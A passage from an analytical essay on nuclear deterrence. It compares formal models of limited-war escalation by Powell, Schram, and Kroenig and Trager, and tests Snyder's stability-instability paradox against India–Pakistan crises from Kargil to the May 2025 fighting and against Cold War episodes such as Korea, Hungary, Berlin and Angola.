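In Powell's game, more force always brings more risk. Schram drops this assumption and makes time the main source of danger. Every week of fighting is another chance for a false alarm, a misread map, or an attack on one side's command system that makes that side fear for its missiles. Evenly matched armies tend to fight longest, because each wins some battles and loses others, and neither has an obvious reason to stop. A very strong army may therefore make a war safer by ending it sooner.

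The defender moves first in this game and chooses p, now the *defender's* chance of winning a conventional war. The army needed for that chance costs K(p). The challenger then decides whether to challenge. If it doesn't, it gets 0 and the defender gets vD − K(p), where vD is the asset's value to the defender. If it does, the defender can fight or give way. If the defender gives way, the challenger gets vC, the asset's value to the challenger, and the defender gets −K(p).

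Once the fighting starts, chance decides how it ends. Schram uses hazard rates, which measure how likely something is to happen in the next moment if it hasn't happened yet. The hazard rate for nuclear exchange is n, and the rate at which the war ends conventionally is a/(p(1 − p)). The second rate is lowest when p is 0.5 and grows very large as p approaches 0 or 1. Adding them gives the rate at which the war ends in one way or the other:

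h = n + a/(p(1 − p))

The probability that the war ends in disaster is n/h. Setting n and a to 1 makes the pattern easy to see, though it puts the risk far above that of any real crisis. An even fight (p = 0.5) then gives h = 5 and a 20 per cent chance of disaster. If p is 0.9, h is about 12.1 and the chance falls to about 8 per cent. At 0.99 it is about 1 per cent. The results for 0.1 and 0.01 are the same as for 0.9 and 0.99, because the war is also short when the defender is very weak.

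A defender that goes to war expects a payoff of (1 − n/h)·p·vD − (n/h)·ND − cD/h, before subtracting what it spent on its army. ND is its loss from a nuclear exchange, cD is its loss per unit of time spent fighting, and 1/h is the war's expected duration. The challenger's payoff has the same form, with 1 − p as its chance of winning.

Nuclear risk gives a defender who expects to fight a reason to avoid a close contest. Schram finds that, when both sides value the asset highly, a defender who would have been strong anyway commits more force as nuclear risk (n) rises, and one who would have been weak commits less. Near p = 0.5, other effects make the pattern less clear. Powell's states respond to greater nuclear danger with restraint, but Schram's may respond by using more force to end the fighting sooner, which is how Schram interprets the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956.

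This result depends on the assumption that longer wars are more dangerous. Schram acknowledges in an appendix that if more force always meant more risk, the model's other main results would survive but this one would not. He also leaves for later research whether a heavier first blow, or the hurried decisions that a fast war demands, might themselves cause escalation. That possibility seems hard to dismiss, because a sudden overwhelming attack leaves less time for a false alarm to occur but also gives a frightened government less time to discover that the alarm is false.

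Schram's finding that nuclear risk may require larger conventional armies comes from a different part of the game. Deterrence works only if the defender would fight and the challenger would rather not. The defender will fight only if p is at least 1 − a·vD/(cD + n·ND). The challenger will stay out only if p is at least a·vC/(cC + n·NC), where cC and NC are the challenger's costs. The defender therefore needs a p that meets the higher of these two thresholds. The next table gives an example with invented values: a is 1, fighting costs each side 2 per unit of time, and a nuclear exchange costs each side 40.

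| Nuclear hazard rate (n) | Chance of winning the defender needs if both value the asset at 1.6 | Chance of winning it needs if both value the asset at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 70% |
| 0.01 | 67% | 75% |
| 0.02 | 57% | 79% |

When the asset is worth 1.6, the defender is willing to fight, and the main difficulty is deterring an eager challenger. Nuclear risk helps deter the challenger, so the defender can rely on a smaller army. When the asset is worth only 0.6, the challenger doubts that the defender will fight. Nuclear risk makes the defender more reluctant, so the defender needs better odds before it will fight. Schram puts West Germany in the first category and many Cold War crises outside Europe in the second. Too much risk can undermine deterrence even for a valuable asset. In this example, once n passes 0.03, the defender's reluctance becomes the main difficulty for the 1.6 asset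 too, and the required army starts growing again.

In Schram's game, war always becomes less likely as n rises and more likely as n falls. This agrees with Snyder's comparison, in which a safer nuclear balance would bring more conventional war. But part of the decline in war comes from defenders who give way, and if neither side values the asset highly, a rise in n can make the challenger more likely to take it. A count of battles alone would miss this effect and show only an improvement.

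Schram and Powell also disagree about whether a defender can prove its resolve without a war. In Powell's game, raising the nuclear risk has no downside unless fighting breaks out, so an unresolved defender could easily do the same, and a resolved one can distinguish itself only by sometimes going to war. Schram's defender can buy a larger army than an unresolved defender would pay for, and the challenger sees this and is deterred. This result is more hopeful, though Schram lets only the defender arm and accepts that some findings might not hold if the challenger could arm too.

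### Chosen or accidental escalation

The models differ mainly in how a limited war becomes an unlimited one. In Kroenig and Trager's model, leaders decide whether to have a nuclear war. In Schram's, leaders never choose one, because the disputed asset isn't worth national suicide to either side, so nuclear war starts only through accidents and acts in the field that neither government intended. In Powell's, the defender decides how much risk to run but doesn't control the outcome.

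Under these assumptions, secure second-strike forces reduce b₁ and b₂, and with them the temptation to launch deliberately, but they don't necessarily reduce n. Larger arsenals and decentralised control over launches can both help a deterrent survive a first strike, but Schram lists both among the things that raise n. Kroenig and Trager count larger arsenals on both sides as a sign of greater stability when coding their historical data. A state that built more missiles and let its submarine captains fire without orders would make deliberate nuclear war less likely and accidental nuclear war more likely. The effect on small conflicts could go either way.

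Leaders also have options short of all-out war. *Threading the Needle* notes that a state losing a limited fight might use a few low-yield nuclear weapons just to avoid a damaging concession. The challenger's own second-strike capability makes this threat less believable, because the exchange that followed would probably ruin both states. The article treats second-strike strength as a matter of degree, which seems more realistic than the sudden threshold in Kroenig and Trager's game.

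To reduce the risk of accidents, the challenger can keep the fighting inside a fixed area, leave the enemy's submarine bases and mobile missiles alone, use fewer forces, and finish quickly. In Schram's game the last two conflict, because a smaller force may take longer to win. *Threading the Needle* predicts that few challengers will find an operation limited enough to be safe but strong enough to succeed.

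Different assumptions may be correct for different crises. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) sorts crises by how strong the incentives are to use nuclear weapons first and by how far leaders can control escalation. When the incentives are weak, a crisis follows the "stability-instability" model if control is good and the "brinkmanship" model if control is poor. Kroenig and Trager's result would then apply to some rivals and Powell's or Schram's to others, or the results would apply to the same rivals in different years.

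There is less evidence that great wars start by accident than the idea's popularity suggests. A contributor to RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 5*, a discussion among scholars of international security, recalls the historian Marc Trachtenberg's complaint that the theory rests largely on "a specific interpretation of a single historical episode", the July 1914 crisis that led to the First World War. A Soviet officer's order to shoot down a U-2 over Cuba in 1962 is a better example of lost control, but it involved only one missile, and the American and Soviet governments still avoided a war. Trachtenberg's criticism should lower estimates of the accident rate, but it doesn't justify setting the rate at zero, as Kroenig and Trager in effect do.

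Even a very small risk of accidental nuclear escalation can change this result. In the last row of the example, the chance of conventional war was 20 per cent. Suppose any conventional war has a probability r of turning nuclear by mistake, with a loss of 10 to each side. State 1 stands to gain at most 0.2 from war, and the accident risk reduces that by 10r. If r is 1 per cent, the chance of war falls to 10 per cent, and if r is 2 per cent, State 1 never attacks. If the loss were 1,000, a risk of 0.02 per cent would be enough to prevent any attack. Two people could then accept the rest of Snyder's argument and still disagree about whether there is a paradox, because one put the risk at 0.01 per cent and the other at 0.03 per cent.

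The accident risk also deters State 2. Suppose State 1 could occupy a tenth of the province overnight, without a battle. State 2 would have to start a war to get it back. At a 2 per cent risk of accident, the expected damage to State 2 would be 0.2 and the land is worth only 0.1, so it would do better to let the land go. The same risk that deters State 1 from open war would therefore leave it free to take small pieces of territory, as long as it took them before State 2 could resist.

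## India and Pakistan: does safety or danger permit small attacks?

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Within a year their soldiers were fighting for mountain posts in Kashmir, and the two countries have fought or come close to fighting several times since. Most scholars who tried to explain this used Snyder's paradox, but Kapur noticed in 2005 that they disagreed about how it worked. Kenneth Waltz, well known for arguing that nuclear weapons keep the peace, held that small fights were possible because large ones had become impossible, so attackers could rely on a small war staying small. Lowell Dittmer wrote instead that "fear of escalation to the nuclear level" made violence easier, which implies that attackers feel safe because a small war might grow.

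The violence stems from a dispute over Kashmir, whose ruler joined the territory to India in 1947. Pakistan considers this illegal and notes that India never held the vote on it that India's first prime minister promised. A Line of Control now divides Indian from Pakistani Kashmir. According to Kapur, India would accept that line as a permanent border, but Pakistan would not. This makes Pakistan the revisionist side, although India has also taken disputed ground, such as the Siachen Glacier. Pakistan is also much weaker than India, and Kapur's whole argument depends on that weakness.

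### A weak challenger

India had about 1.17 million active troops to Pakistan's 550,000, and 744 combat aircraft to 374, according to Kapur's figures from the early 2000s. The difference is much smaller near the border because India spreads its forces across a large country, and Pakistan might even have the advantage in the first weeks of a war. But India could have about 25 divisions against Pakistan's 21 after three weeks, and 28 against 21 after six. Kapur thinks this would be enough for India to win decisively over some months.

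Suppose both governments were sure that no conventional war between them would turn nuclear. If Pakistan seized a ridge, India could bring up its divisions and invade Pakistan without fearing a nuclear attack on its cities. Pakistan's leaders would know this and would mostly avoid such attacks. Snyder's logic, applied to a weak challenger, therefore predicts a cautious Pakistan and a bold India. Kapur saw nearly the reverse up to 2005. Pakistan, or fighters it supported, kept crossing the Line of Control, and India did not strike back across it.

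His explanation is that the danger of nuclear war protected Pakistan. An Indian government that wanted to answer a small attack with a full invasion had to reckon with what Pakistan might do once it began to lose. India therefore held back, and Pakistan could carry on. The danger had a second use as well. Foreign governments that would otherwise ignore a skirmish in the mountains might step in to prevent a nuclear war, and Pakistan hoped they would press India into a better settlement than Pakistan could get alone. (India has consistently rejected outside mediation.)

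Kapur's argument requires a low risk that a raid leads straight to nuclear war, or Pakistan wouldn't dare to raid. It also requires a substantial risk that a full-scale Indian invasion leads to nuclear war, or India would invade. He accepts that extreme instability would discourage small attacks too, so violence should be most common at intermediate levels of instability. The weak neighbour in the earlier border-strip example, which followed Powell's trade-off between power and risk, relied on the same difference between the two risks.

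The political scientist Michael Cohen, who replied to Kapur in 2013, remarks that the two camps might be talking past each other unless somebody says what these probabilities are. That seems right about raids, since Snyder and Kapur can both say that a raid is unlikely to turn nuclear, but they disagree about larger wars. Christopher Watterson tested both versions of the paradox on the 1999 Kargil war in a 2017 article and concluded that they are incompatible. The two versions differ on how much nuclear risk leaders see, and on whether the side with more military power or the side with more resolve wins a small conflict.

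Snyder was describing what happens when both sides have a secure second strike and know it, so Kapur's argument doesn't necessarily refute him. In 2004, Krepon thought the paradox's fit with South Asia might become clearer once India and Pakistan felt sure of their second-strike capability. If the nuclear balance was still unstable in 1999, a theory about stable balances has little bearing on that year's war. Kapur has a good case against his real target, the scholars who applied the paradox to the region without asking which side was weaker.

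Cohen thinks even this concedes too much, because he finds South Asia and Cold War Europe very alike. He cites later estimates that NATO and Soviet forces were near parity, which would weaken the contrast between a dominant Soviet Union and a weaker Pakistan. He also likens Pakistan's move at Kargil to Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba. Khrushchev was also challenging a stronger rival, so the Cold War had at least one weaker challenger, like Pakistan.

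The best evidence that nuclear weapons acted as a shield for Pakistan comes from what Pakistani officials told Kapur. Benazir Bhutto, who was prime minister when Pakistan began to back the revolt in Kashmir, recalled that top army officers were convinced India "could not resort to conventional war" because Pakistan had a nuclear deterrent. Jalil Jilani, a senior foreign ministry official, said in 2004 that a conventional conflict could always "get out of hand", and that recognising this had deterred India. Both statements fit the theory closely, but Bhutto was speaking fifteen years later about what other people had believed. Jilani had a reason to stress the danger whether or not he believed in it, since a threat of escalation deters only people who take it seriously.

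### The insurgents came before the tests

Pakistan started wars with India over Kashmir in 1947 and 1965, before it had nuclear weapons. Ganguly's *Nuclear Stability in South Asia* recounts that General Zia ul-Haq's government also helped Sikh insurgents in Indian Punjab in the 1980s. A revolt broke out in Indian Kashmir in December 1989, after years in which India had rigged elections and arrested elected politicians. Pakistan trained and armed fighters there through the 1990s.

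The 1998 tests therefore cannot explain Pakistan's support for insurgents. Kapur dates the nuclear period from the late 1980s, when Pakistan could probably have assembled a nuclear weapon at short notice. Krepon also noticed that Pakistan's active support for militancy in Kashmir coincided with this covert capability.

Ganguly grants that Pakistan grew bolder as its arsenal grew, but points to other changes in the same years. The Soviet war in Afghanistan ended, which freed military resources for use elsewhere. Kashmiris independently rose against India, which gave Pakistan a rebellion to support. And once Pakistan had armed the militant groups, it may not have controlled all of them. These changes could have led to more attacks even without nuclear weapons. The timing fits both explanations, so it can't show which is right. Nuclear weapons may have had more effect on how India responded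 than on why the attacks began.

Two crises before the tests came close to war. In 1987 India held its largest military exercise ever, Brasstacks, partly to warn Pakistan to stay out of Punjab, and became alarmed when it lost track of a Pakistani armoured unit. American and Soviet ambassadors helped calm the crisis. In 1990 India deployed as many as 200,000 soldiers and paramilitaries in Kashmir, while Bhutto promised a "thousand-year war". The American envoy Robert Gates told Pakistan's leaders that their country lost every American war game of a conflict with India and that they should expect no American support. Kapur says Pakistan wanted foreigners to step in, and they did, but Pakistan must have hoped for a more supportive message.

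The table lists the main crises since the tests. The death tolls are official or commonly reported figures, and the two governments dispute many of them.

| Crisis | Deaths | Highest level of force | How it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kargil, May–July 1999 | 527 Indians by India's count; 453 Pakistanis by Pakistan's, with other estimates far higher | Infantry, artillery and Indian air strikes, all on the Indian side of the Line of Control | India retook key heights; Pakistan withdrew under American pressure |
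| Mobilisation, December 2001–October 2002 | 9 at the Indian Parliament and over 30 at Kaluchak, besides the attackers; 798 Indian soldiers during the mobilisation | About 500,000 Indian troops at the border, but no invasion | Pakistan promised to restrain militants; India withdrew |
| Mumbai, November 2008 | 166, besides the attackers | No Indian strike | Foreign pressure and arrests in Pakistan |
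| Uri, September 2016 | 19 Indian soldiers; Pakistan admitted to losing 2 | Indian ground raids just across the Line of Control | India called its operation finished; Pakistan denied that it had taken place |
| Balakot, February 2019 | 40 Indian police; then 6 Indian airmen and a civilian | Indian air strike inside Pakistan, and a Pakistani air strike in reply | Pakistan returned a captured pilot |
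| Pahalgam, April–May 2025 | 26 at Pahalgam; then roughly 50 in Pakistan and 25 in India | Missile, drone and air attacks, including on air bases | Ceasefire on 10 May |

### Kargil and the Line of Control

In February 1999 the two prime ministers signed a declaration at Lahore on preventing conflict. Within weeks Pakistani troops were occupying heights on the Indian side of the Line of Control, near the town of Kargil. They took a strip 8 to 12 kilometres deep along about 150 kilometres of front, from which they could threaten the road that supplied Indian forces in the region. Most of the men belonged to a Pakistani army unit, the Northern Light Infantry, though Pakistan said they were Kashmiri fighters.

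India discovered them in May and first sent infantry up the slopes, which suffered heavy losses. Its air force joined in on 26 May. Five days later Pakistan's foreign secretary said his country would not hesitate to use "any weapon in our arsenal", which most observers took for a veiled nuclear threat.

India had the forces for a wider war, including two strike corps ready in Punjab, but it kept the fighting to the Kargil area. It also forbade its pilots to cross the Line of Control, even though this left them more exposed to ground fire. Ganguly stresses that India behaved quite differently in 1965. Within a week of the start of that war in Kashmir, its army invaded Pakistani Punjab and went on to reach the outskirts of Lahore. India did this despite an untested prime minister, fewer modern aircraft than Pakistan, and a real worry that China might attack from the north.

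Ganguly thinks Pakistan's nuclear weapons were the main reason for the change, and Kapur thinks they were at least part of the reason. Ganguly sees this as evidence that deterrence works, because the fighting stayed on a few ridges when it would once have spread. But Kapur thinks Pakistan was counting on India's restraint when it sent its soldiers across the Line of Control.

Ganguly and Kapur disagree largely because they compare Kargil with different things. Ganguly compares it with the larger war it did not become, while Kapur compares it with a world without nuclear weapons, in which Pakistan might never have attacked. They could both be right. The Indian government's review of the war, which Krepon quotes, judged that a major conventional war was still possible "but only up to a given threshold", and that Pakistan had exploited the margin.

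The evidence that nuclear fear held India back is weaker than this agreement suggests. Ganguly admits that no public statement incontrovertibly shows that it did, and he reaches his conclusion mainly by ruling out other explanations. He rules out foreign opinion partly because the Indian government had few qualms about using force and faced an election with the public angry. But such a government might still value foreign opinion during a war, especially when that opinion was on its side. By mid-June India was also retaking important positions without crossing the line. With India winning and American pressure falling on Pakistan, Indian leaders had less reason to widen the war than if they had been losing.

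In late June the American general Anthony Zinni told Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, to end the operation, and on 4 July President Clinton told Sharif that Pakistan's withdrawal had to be unconditional. The United States refused to tie the withdrawal to a settlement of the Kashmir dispute, though Clinton promised to take a "personal interest" in the two countries' efforts to reach one. Sharif announced the withdrawal on 12 July.

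So mediators came, but they took India's side. Kapur concedes that Pakistan's hopes of foreign support were little more than wishful thinking. He adds that Pakistan lost hundreds of soldiers and became diplomatically isolated, and that tension with the army contributed to a coup in October. Pakistan also lost its hold on the heights, even if nuclear weapons did save it from an invasion in 1999.

### The mobilisation of 2001–02

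Indian leaders concluded from Kargil that if Pakistan could fight a limited war without setting off a nuclear one, India could too. General V. P. Malik, who had commanded the Indian army during the war, told Kapur that "Kargil showed the way". A senior army officer told Kapur that many Indian policymakers had come to think Pakistan would not use nuclear weapons "until it is half gone".

On 13 December 2001 gunmen attacked the Indian Parliament. India blamed two groups based in Pakistan, Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Mohammed, and began the largest mobilisation in its history. It demanded that Pakistan close the militants' training camps, stop them from crossing into Kashmir, and hand over twenty suspects. Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's military ruler, banned both groups in January. Fewer fighters crossed for a time, though snow in the mountains may have contributed as much as the ban. In May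 2002 gunmen killed more than thirty people at an army camp at Kaluchak, most of them soldiers' wives and children.

An Indian invasion looked imminent for some weeks. American officials pressed Musharraf to stop the infiltration, and in June India reported that infiltration was declining. The troops began to go home in October, though Pakistan never handed over the twenty suspects.

Ganguly again argues that Pakistan's nuclear weapons were the main reason India did not go to war. The case is weaker than for Kargil, because India had several other reasons not to attack. By the time its army was in position, Pakistan had mobilised too, so India could not achieve surprise. Pakistan was also America's ally in the war in Afghanistan. India seems to have lacked the mobile troops and night-vision equipment for quick raids on the camps, though Ganguly answers that this can't explain why it did not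 fight a larger war. Kapur lists nuclear risk as one consideration among several.

Kapur gives more weight to the direction of change. As Indian leaders became more confident that a limited war would not turn nuclear, India grew bolder and Pakistan became more careful, though slowly and incompletely. On his theory, a more stable balance should have this effect when the challenger is the weaker side. If so, measures that make nuclear escalation less likely would also reduce small attacks, so his advice is the opposite of NATO's Cold War practice. He is rightly cautious about the evidence. International pressure on Pakistan was also growing in those years, and India had become more willing to talk about Kashmir. The Indian government's count of terrorist incidents in Jammu and Kashmir fell only from 4,522 in 2001 to 4,038 in 2002.

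Cohen has another explanation for Pakistan's greater caution. He thinks Snyder's paradox describes South Asia, but its effect wears off because leaders become more cautious after a frightening crisis. Khrushchev pursued a more moderate policy after October 1962, when he believed nuclear war was about to begin. Cohen suggests that the ten-month crisis of 2002 may have made Musharraf, whom he interviewed in 2010, more moderate too. Krepon noticed a similar pattern in diplomacy. The superpowers set up a hotline within a year of the Cuban crisis, and India and Pakistan opened talks on nuclear risks after Kargil and the 2002 crisis.

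If Cohen is right, a stable balance encourages small attacks mainly by leaders who have not yet had such a fright, and the lesson may be lost when a leader who learned it leaves office. Musharraf resigned in August 2008, and gunmen attacked Mumbai three months later. The timing is suggestive at best, because nobody has shown that his resignation had anything to do with the attack.

### From Mumbai to Balakot

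In the Mumbai attack of 26 to 29 November 2008, ten members of Lashkar-e-Taiba landed by boat and killed people at hotels, a railway station and a Jewish centre. India suspended peace talks and passed its evidence to foreign governments, and Pakistan arrested several of the group's leaders. India did not strike Pakistan, which fits Kapur's account, in which nuclear danger restrains the stronger state.

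The attack itself is harder to explain with any theory of deterrence. David Headley, one of the plotters, said he had dealt with Pakistani intelligence officers, but how far the Pakistani state directed the operation is still disputed. Snyder's and Kapur's arguments are both about governments that weigh risks. If the militants acted largely on their own, neither argument explains why they attacked, though Kapur's may still explain why India did not retaliate with force.

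The crisis also nearly escalated by accident. Someone pretending to be India's foreign minister called Pakistan's president and threatened war, and Pakistan put its air force on high alert.

India's policy changed in 2016. On 18 September gunmen killed Indian soldiers at a base near Uri, in Kashmir. Eleven days later India announced that its special forces had crossed the Line of Control overnight and attacked places from which militants were preparing to infiltrate. Indian soldiers had made such raids before, but earlier governments had kept quiet about them. Pakistan denied the raid and said there had only been shooting across the line. The denial was probably useful to both sides, because Pakistan did not have to respond to a raid it said had not happened.

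On 14 February 2019, a suicide bomber from Jaish-e-Mohammed killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama, in Kashmir. On 26 February, Indian aircraft bombed what India called a training camp near Balakot. It was India's first bombing of Pakistan proper, outside disputed Kashmir, since the 1971 war. India said it had killed many militants. Pakistan said the bombs had hit trees, and satellite images showed the main buildings still standing.

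Pakistani aircraft dropped bombs near Indian military positions the next day, shot down an Indian fighter, and captured its pilot. In the confusion an Indian missile crew shot down one of India's own helicopters. Pakistan sent the pilot home on 1 March, and each government told its public that it had won.

### May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, nearly all of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India began Operation Sindoor with strikes on what it called terrorist sites, some in Pakistani Kashmir and some in Pakistan's Punjab province, the country's political and military heartland. Over the next three days both sides attacked military targets with drones and missiles. On 10 May India hit several Pakistani air bases, including one at Rawalpindi, where the Pakistani army has its headquarters. A ceasefire began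 that afternoon. India has since added the names of six service members killed in the operation to its national war memorial, according to The Week's *Indian soldiers killed in action during Operation Sindoor* (2026).

The two countries give different accounts of how the fighting stopped. President Trump announced the ceasefire and took credit for it, and Pakistan thanked him. India said that the two militaries had arranged it directly. General Anil Chauhan, then India's most senior officer, has given a fuller account since retiring. According to Hindustan Times' *'Pakistan asked for ceasefire, we kept them waiting'* (2026), he said that India had more waves of strikes planned when Pakistan asked for a ceasefire, and that Pakistan asked because it believed its own strikes had succeeded.

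The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026) reports that Chauhan also said India always planned to strike last, and that Pakistan had trouble finding evidence of any damage in India. This is India's account, and it flatters India. If it is even partly right, though, the fighting stopped because Pakistan thought it had done better than it had. When both sides want to strike last, a war can end only if one of them gives up that aim or mistakenly thinks it has achieved it, which is not a dependable way to end wars between nuclear powers.

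The same article in The Week describes an accident of the kind Jervis warned about. India had launched loitering munitions, drones that circle in search of a target and then dive on it, to find Pakistani radars near the air base at Sargodha. Chauhan said that one of them may have failed to find a radar and come down on the Kirana Hills, where Pakistan has a nuclear facility. No Indian leader had ordered an attack there. A frightened Pakistani commander could have taken it for the start of an attempt to disarm Pakistan, but that did not happen. The episode is a reason to think that such accidents are fairly common in limited wars and that most do not lead to disaster.

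### What India's deeper strikes imply

India did not strike Pakistan in 2008. In 2016 its soldiers went a short way across the Line of Control, in 2019 its aircraft bombed Pakistan proper, and in 2025 it attacked Pakistani air force bases. Fear of nuclear war no longer stops India from retaliating across the line, if it ever did.

India's deeper strikes fit Kapur's explanation better than they first appear to, because he expected India to become bolder as its confidence in the nuclear balance grew. Snyder's logic leads to the same expectation. India is the stronger side, and although it may not want more of Kashmir, it does want to change how Pakistan behaves. If Indian leaders believe that nuclear weapons limit escalation, they should be less inhibited about using force below that limit. Because the strikes fit both explanations, they provide little evidence for choosing between them. India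 and Pakistan may also have moved between the types of crisis that Bell and Macdonald (2019) distinguish.

The explanations should predict different behavior by Pakistan. As India strikes deeper, nuclear danger protects Pakistan from fewer kinds of retaliation, so Kapur's theory implies that attacks from its territory should become rarer. The attacks at Uri, Pulwama and Pahalgam show at least that they did not end. A defender of the theory could reply that nuclear danger still protects what matters most, since no Indian army has invaded, and that Pakistan's generals may be willing to accept a few nights of missile strikes.

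Another possible reply is that the militants decide for themselves when to attack, so their recent attacks reveal little about the Pakistani government's calculations. This could save the prediction, but it would raise the same question about older militant attacks, which make up much of the evidence that nuclear weapons emboldened Pakistan.

Better weapons may also help explain the change in India's behaviour. In 2002 it seems to have lacked the equipment for quick, precise raids. By 2025 it had cruise missiles and armed drones that could hit a chosen building from well inside its own airspace. A government under public pressure to respond to a massacre will tend to use such weapons if it has them, whatever it thinks about nuclear escalation. India's growing reach and growing confidence would both make strikes more likely, so it is impossible to tell from its behaviour alone how much each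 contributed.

Writers in India and Pakistan now worry about different versions of the paradox, and in each version the other country would be to blame. The Pakistani scholar Akhtar argues in *Managed Stability to Competitive Deterrence* that India is adapting its doctrine to make room for war below the nuclear threshold, which is close to what NATO feared from Soviet divisions. The fear in India is the one Kapur described. In September 2026, Chauhan warned that Pakistan's new defence pacts could make it overconfident and called its use of proxies a major concern, according to Rana (2026) in *Pak pacts may fuel ‘overconfidence’*.

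Kapur has since generalized his argument into what he calls "strategic pessimism". According to New Paradigms Forum's *South Asian Stability & Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, he regards it as a more fundamental challenge to nuclear optimists than the usual warnings about accidents and miscalculation. The reasoning in his 2005 article shows why. Better communications and safer weapons may prevent accidents, but they don't deter a weak state that has correctly judged that it gains from provocation. The 2025 conflict made such gains less obvious. Trump offered to help settle the Kashmir dispute, which was more than Pakistan had gained from Kargil, but India refused, and the fighting damaged Pakistani air bases.

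*One year after their brief war* (Bhatnagar, 2026) finds that trust between India and Pakistan is still low. *What India’s Post Op-Sindoor Strategy Means For Pakistan* (Outlook India, 2026) reports that the Indian government stresses deterrence and leaves less room for talks. Indian officials said in May 2025 that they would treat any future terrorist attack as an act of war. That November, a car bomb near the Red Fort in Delhi killed more than a dozen people, but India did not strike Pakistan.

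As of early December 2026, the two countries do not appear to have fought again. Cohen's theory would explain the quiet if May 2025 badly frightened Pakistan's leaders, and Kapur's would explain it if India's strikes convinced them that their nuclear weapons now gave them less protection from retaliation. But most 18-month periods since 2002 have been about as quiet, apart from shelling along the Line of Control.

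## The Cold War and the statistics of nuclear rivalries

The Cold War is a better test of Snyder's argument than the rivalry between India and Pakistan, because neither of those countries could be confident of retaliating in the years when they first fought as nuclear powers. For roughly the first two decades of the Cold War, the United States had some prospect of destroying the Soviet nuclear force by striking first, and after that it had very little. If secure retaliation invites smaller conflicts, the later period should have more of them.

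### When Soviet retaliation became secure

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, but it could not yet reliably deliver one to an American city. Kroenig and Trager date that ability to 1956. But reaching an enemy's cities is much harder after the enemy has struck first. In September 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles. A month later Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, said publicly that the United States could do at least as much damage after a Soviet surprise attack as the Soviet Union could do in one.

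This changed in the second half of the 1960s, when the Soviet Union put hundreds of missiles into silos and sent a new class of missile submarine to sea. McNamara said in his 1967 speech that neither country could attack the other without being destroyed in retaliation. That makes 1967 a reasonable date, give or take a few years, for when both countries could retaliate in this way.

Some scholars would choose a later date, or doubt that there is one. Avey (2023) reviews books by Mark Bell, Francis Gavin, Brendan Green, and Keir Lieber and Daryl Press that dispute the theory of the "nuclear revolution". According to this theory, nuclear weapons made military victory impossible between states that had them, so arms races and the pursuit of allies should have become mostly pointless. Green argues that American planners spent the 1970s looking for ways to regain an advantage. If Soviet leaders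 feared that the planners might succeed, they did not feel secure in 1967.

### Korea, Hungary and Berlin

North Korea invaded the South in June 1950 with Stalin's approval. The United States then had about three hundred atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had a handful. American troops fought Chinese armies on the ground for more than two years, and Soviet pilots flying under Chinese and North Korean markings fought Americans in the air. Both governments kept the Soviet role quiet. By Snyder's reasoning, such a lopsided nuclear balance should have made everyone warier of conventional war, so Korea is one of the worst cases for his argument.

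The Korean War is a somewhat better case for the view that merely having the bomb makes a state bolder. A Soviet summary of Stalin's talks with the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, in the spring of 1950 mentions the new Soviet bomb as a reason to expect the Americans to stay out. But the Communists had also just won the civil war in China, and the American secretary of state had left South Korea out of a public description of the American defence line in Asia, so Stalin might have agreed to the invasion even without the bomb.

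In late October 1956, an uprising in Hungary brought Imre Nagy to power. Schram recounts that Soviet leaders considered negotiating with Nagy, changed their minds, and sent 30,000 troops to surround Budapest in early November. The revolution was over about a week later. The Eisenhower administration had talked of "rolling back" Soviet influence in Eastern Europe, and Soviet leaders thought the crisis might lead to a confrontation with the West. Schram therefore treats the Soviet Union as a defender that used a great deal of force partly to win quickly, because a longer war could turn nuclear. Khrushchev later told his son that the Americans had possibly not intervened because they "simply did not have time".

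As Schram admits, there are many reasons to end a revolution quickly. Soviet leaders also had grounds for thinking that the West would not fight. The American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had said in a speech on 27 October 1956 that the United States did not see the countries of Eastern Europe as potential military allies. In August 1968, when its nuclear forces were far more secure, the Soviet Union did much the same thing in Czechoslovakia as it had in Hungary, with several times as many troops, and the West again did not respond with force. The change in the nuclear balance between 1956 and 1968 seems to have made little difference to either side's behaviour.

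Berlin fits Snyder's timing even less well. Khrushchev began the crisis in November 1958 by giving the Western powers six months to leave the city. In 1961 East Germany built the Berlin Wall, and that October American and Soviet tanks faced each other across a checkpoint for most of a day. The Soviet second strike was still weak then. By 1971, when it was strong, the pressure had eased enough for the four occupying powers to sign an agreement on the city.

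Khrushchev had boasted of missiles he did not have, and until 1961 many Americans believed him. Snyder's argument depends on what leaders believe, so the bluff could have had the same effect on American leaders as a secure force, but Khrushchev knew he was bluffing. If nuclear weapons gave him confidence over Berlin, it was because he thought an American president would not risk even a few cities, and a fairly small and vulnerable arsenal could create that risk.

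A better defence of Snyder is that the Soviet Union had less to complain about by 1971. The Wall had stopped East Germans from leaving through Berlin, and West Germany was beginning to accept the postwar borders. The paradox applies only when one side is dissatisfied. This defence is plausible, but it makes Europe a weak test of the paradox. The border between the two alliances was quiet both before and after Soviet retaliation became secure, and NATO's coupling policies were in place for most of that time.

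### The wars outside Europe

Soviet behaviour in Africa and Asia fits the timing better. In 1975 the Soviet Union armed one of three movements competing to rule Angola, and Cuba sent troops to fight for it, about 36,000 by the following spring. In 1977 and 1978 the Soviet Union flew weapons to Ethiopia for its war with Somalia, and Cuban troops fought there too. In December 1979 the Soviet army invaded Afghanistan, where the United States then armed the resistance. Soviet officials said in these years that the world "correlation of forces" had moved in their favour, partly because of nuclear parity. American critics of détente, the relaxation of tension between the superpowers in the 1970s, made the same connection.

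Historians who have worked in the archives tend to give more weight to local events. Portugal's dictatorship fell in April 1974 and its African empire collapsed within two years, which created a war in Angola that outsiders could join. Piero Gleijeses found that Fidel Castro decided to send Cuban troops without consulting Moscow. The United States had just left Vietnam, and Congress cut off covert aid to the Cubans' opponents in Angola, so the Soviet Union had good reason to expect little resistance. Odd Arne Westad traces some of the Soviet Union's later boldness to success in Angola, which persuaded Soviet officials that they could back revolutions abroad without giving up détente.

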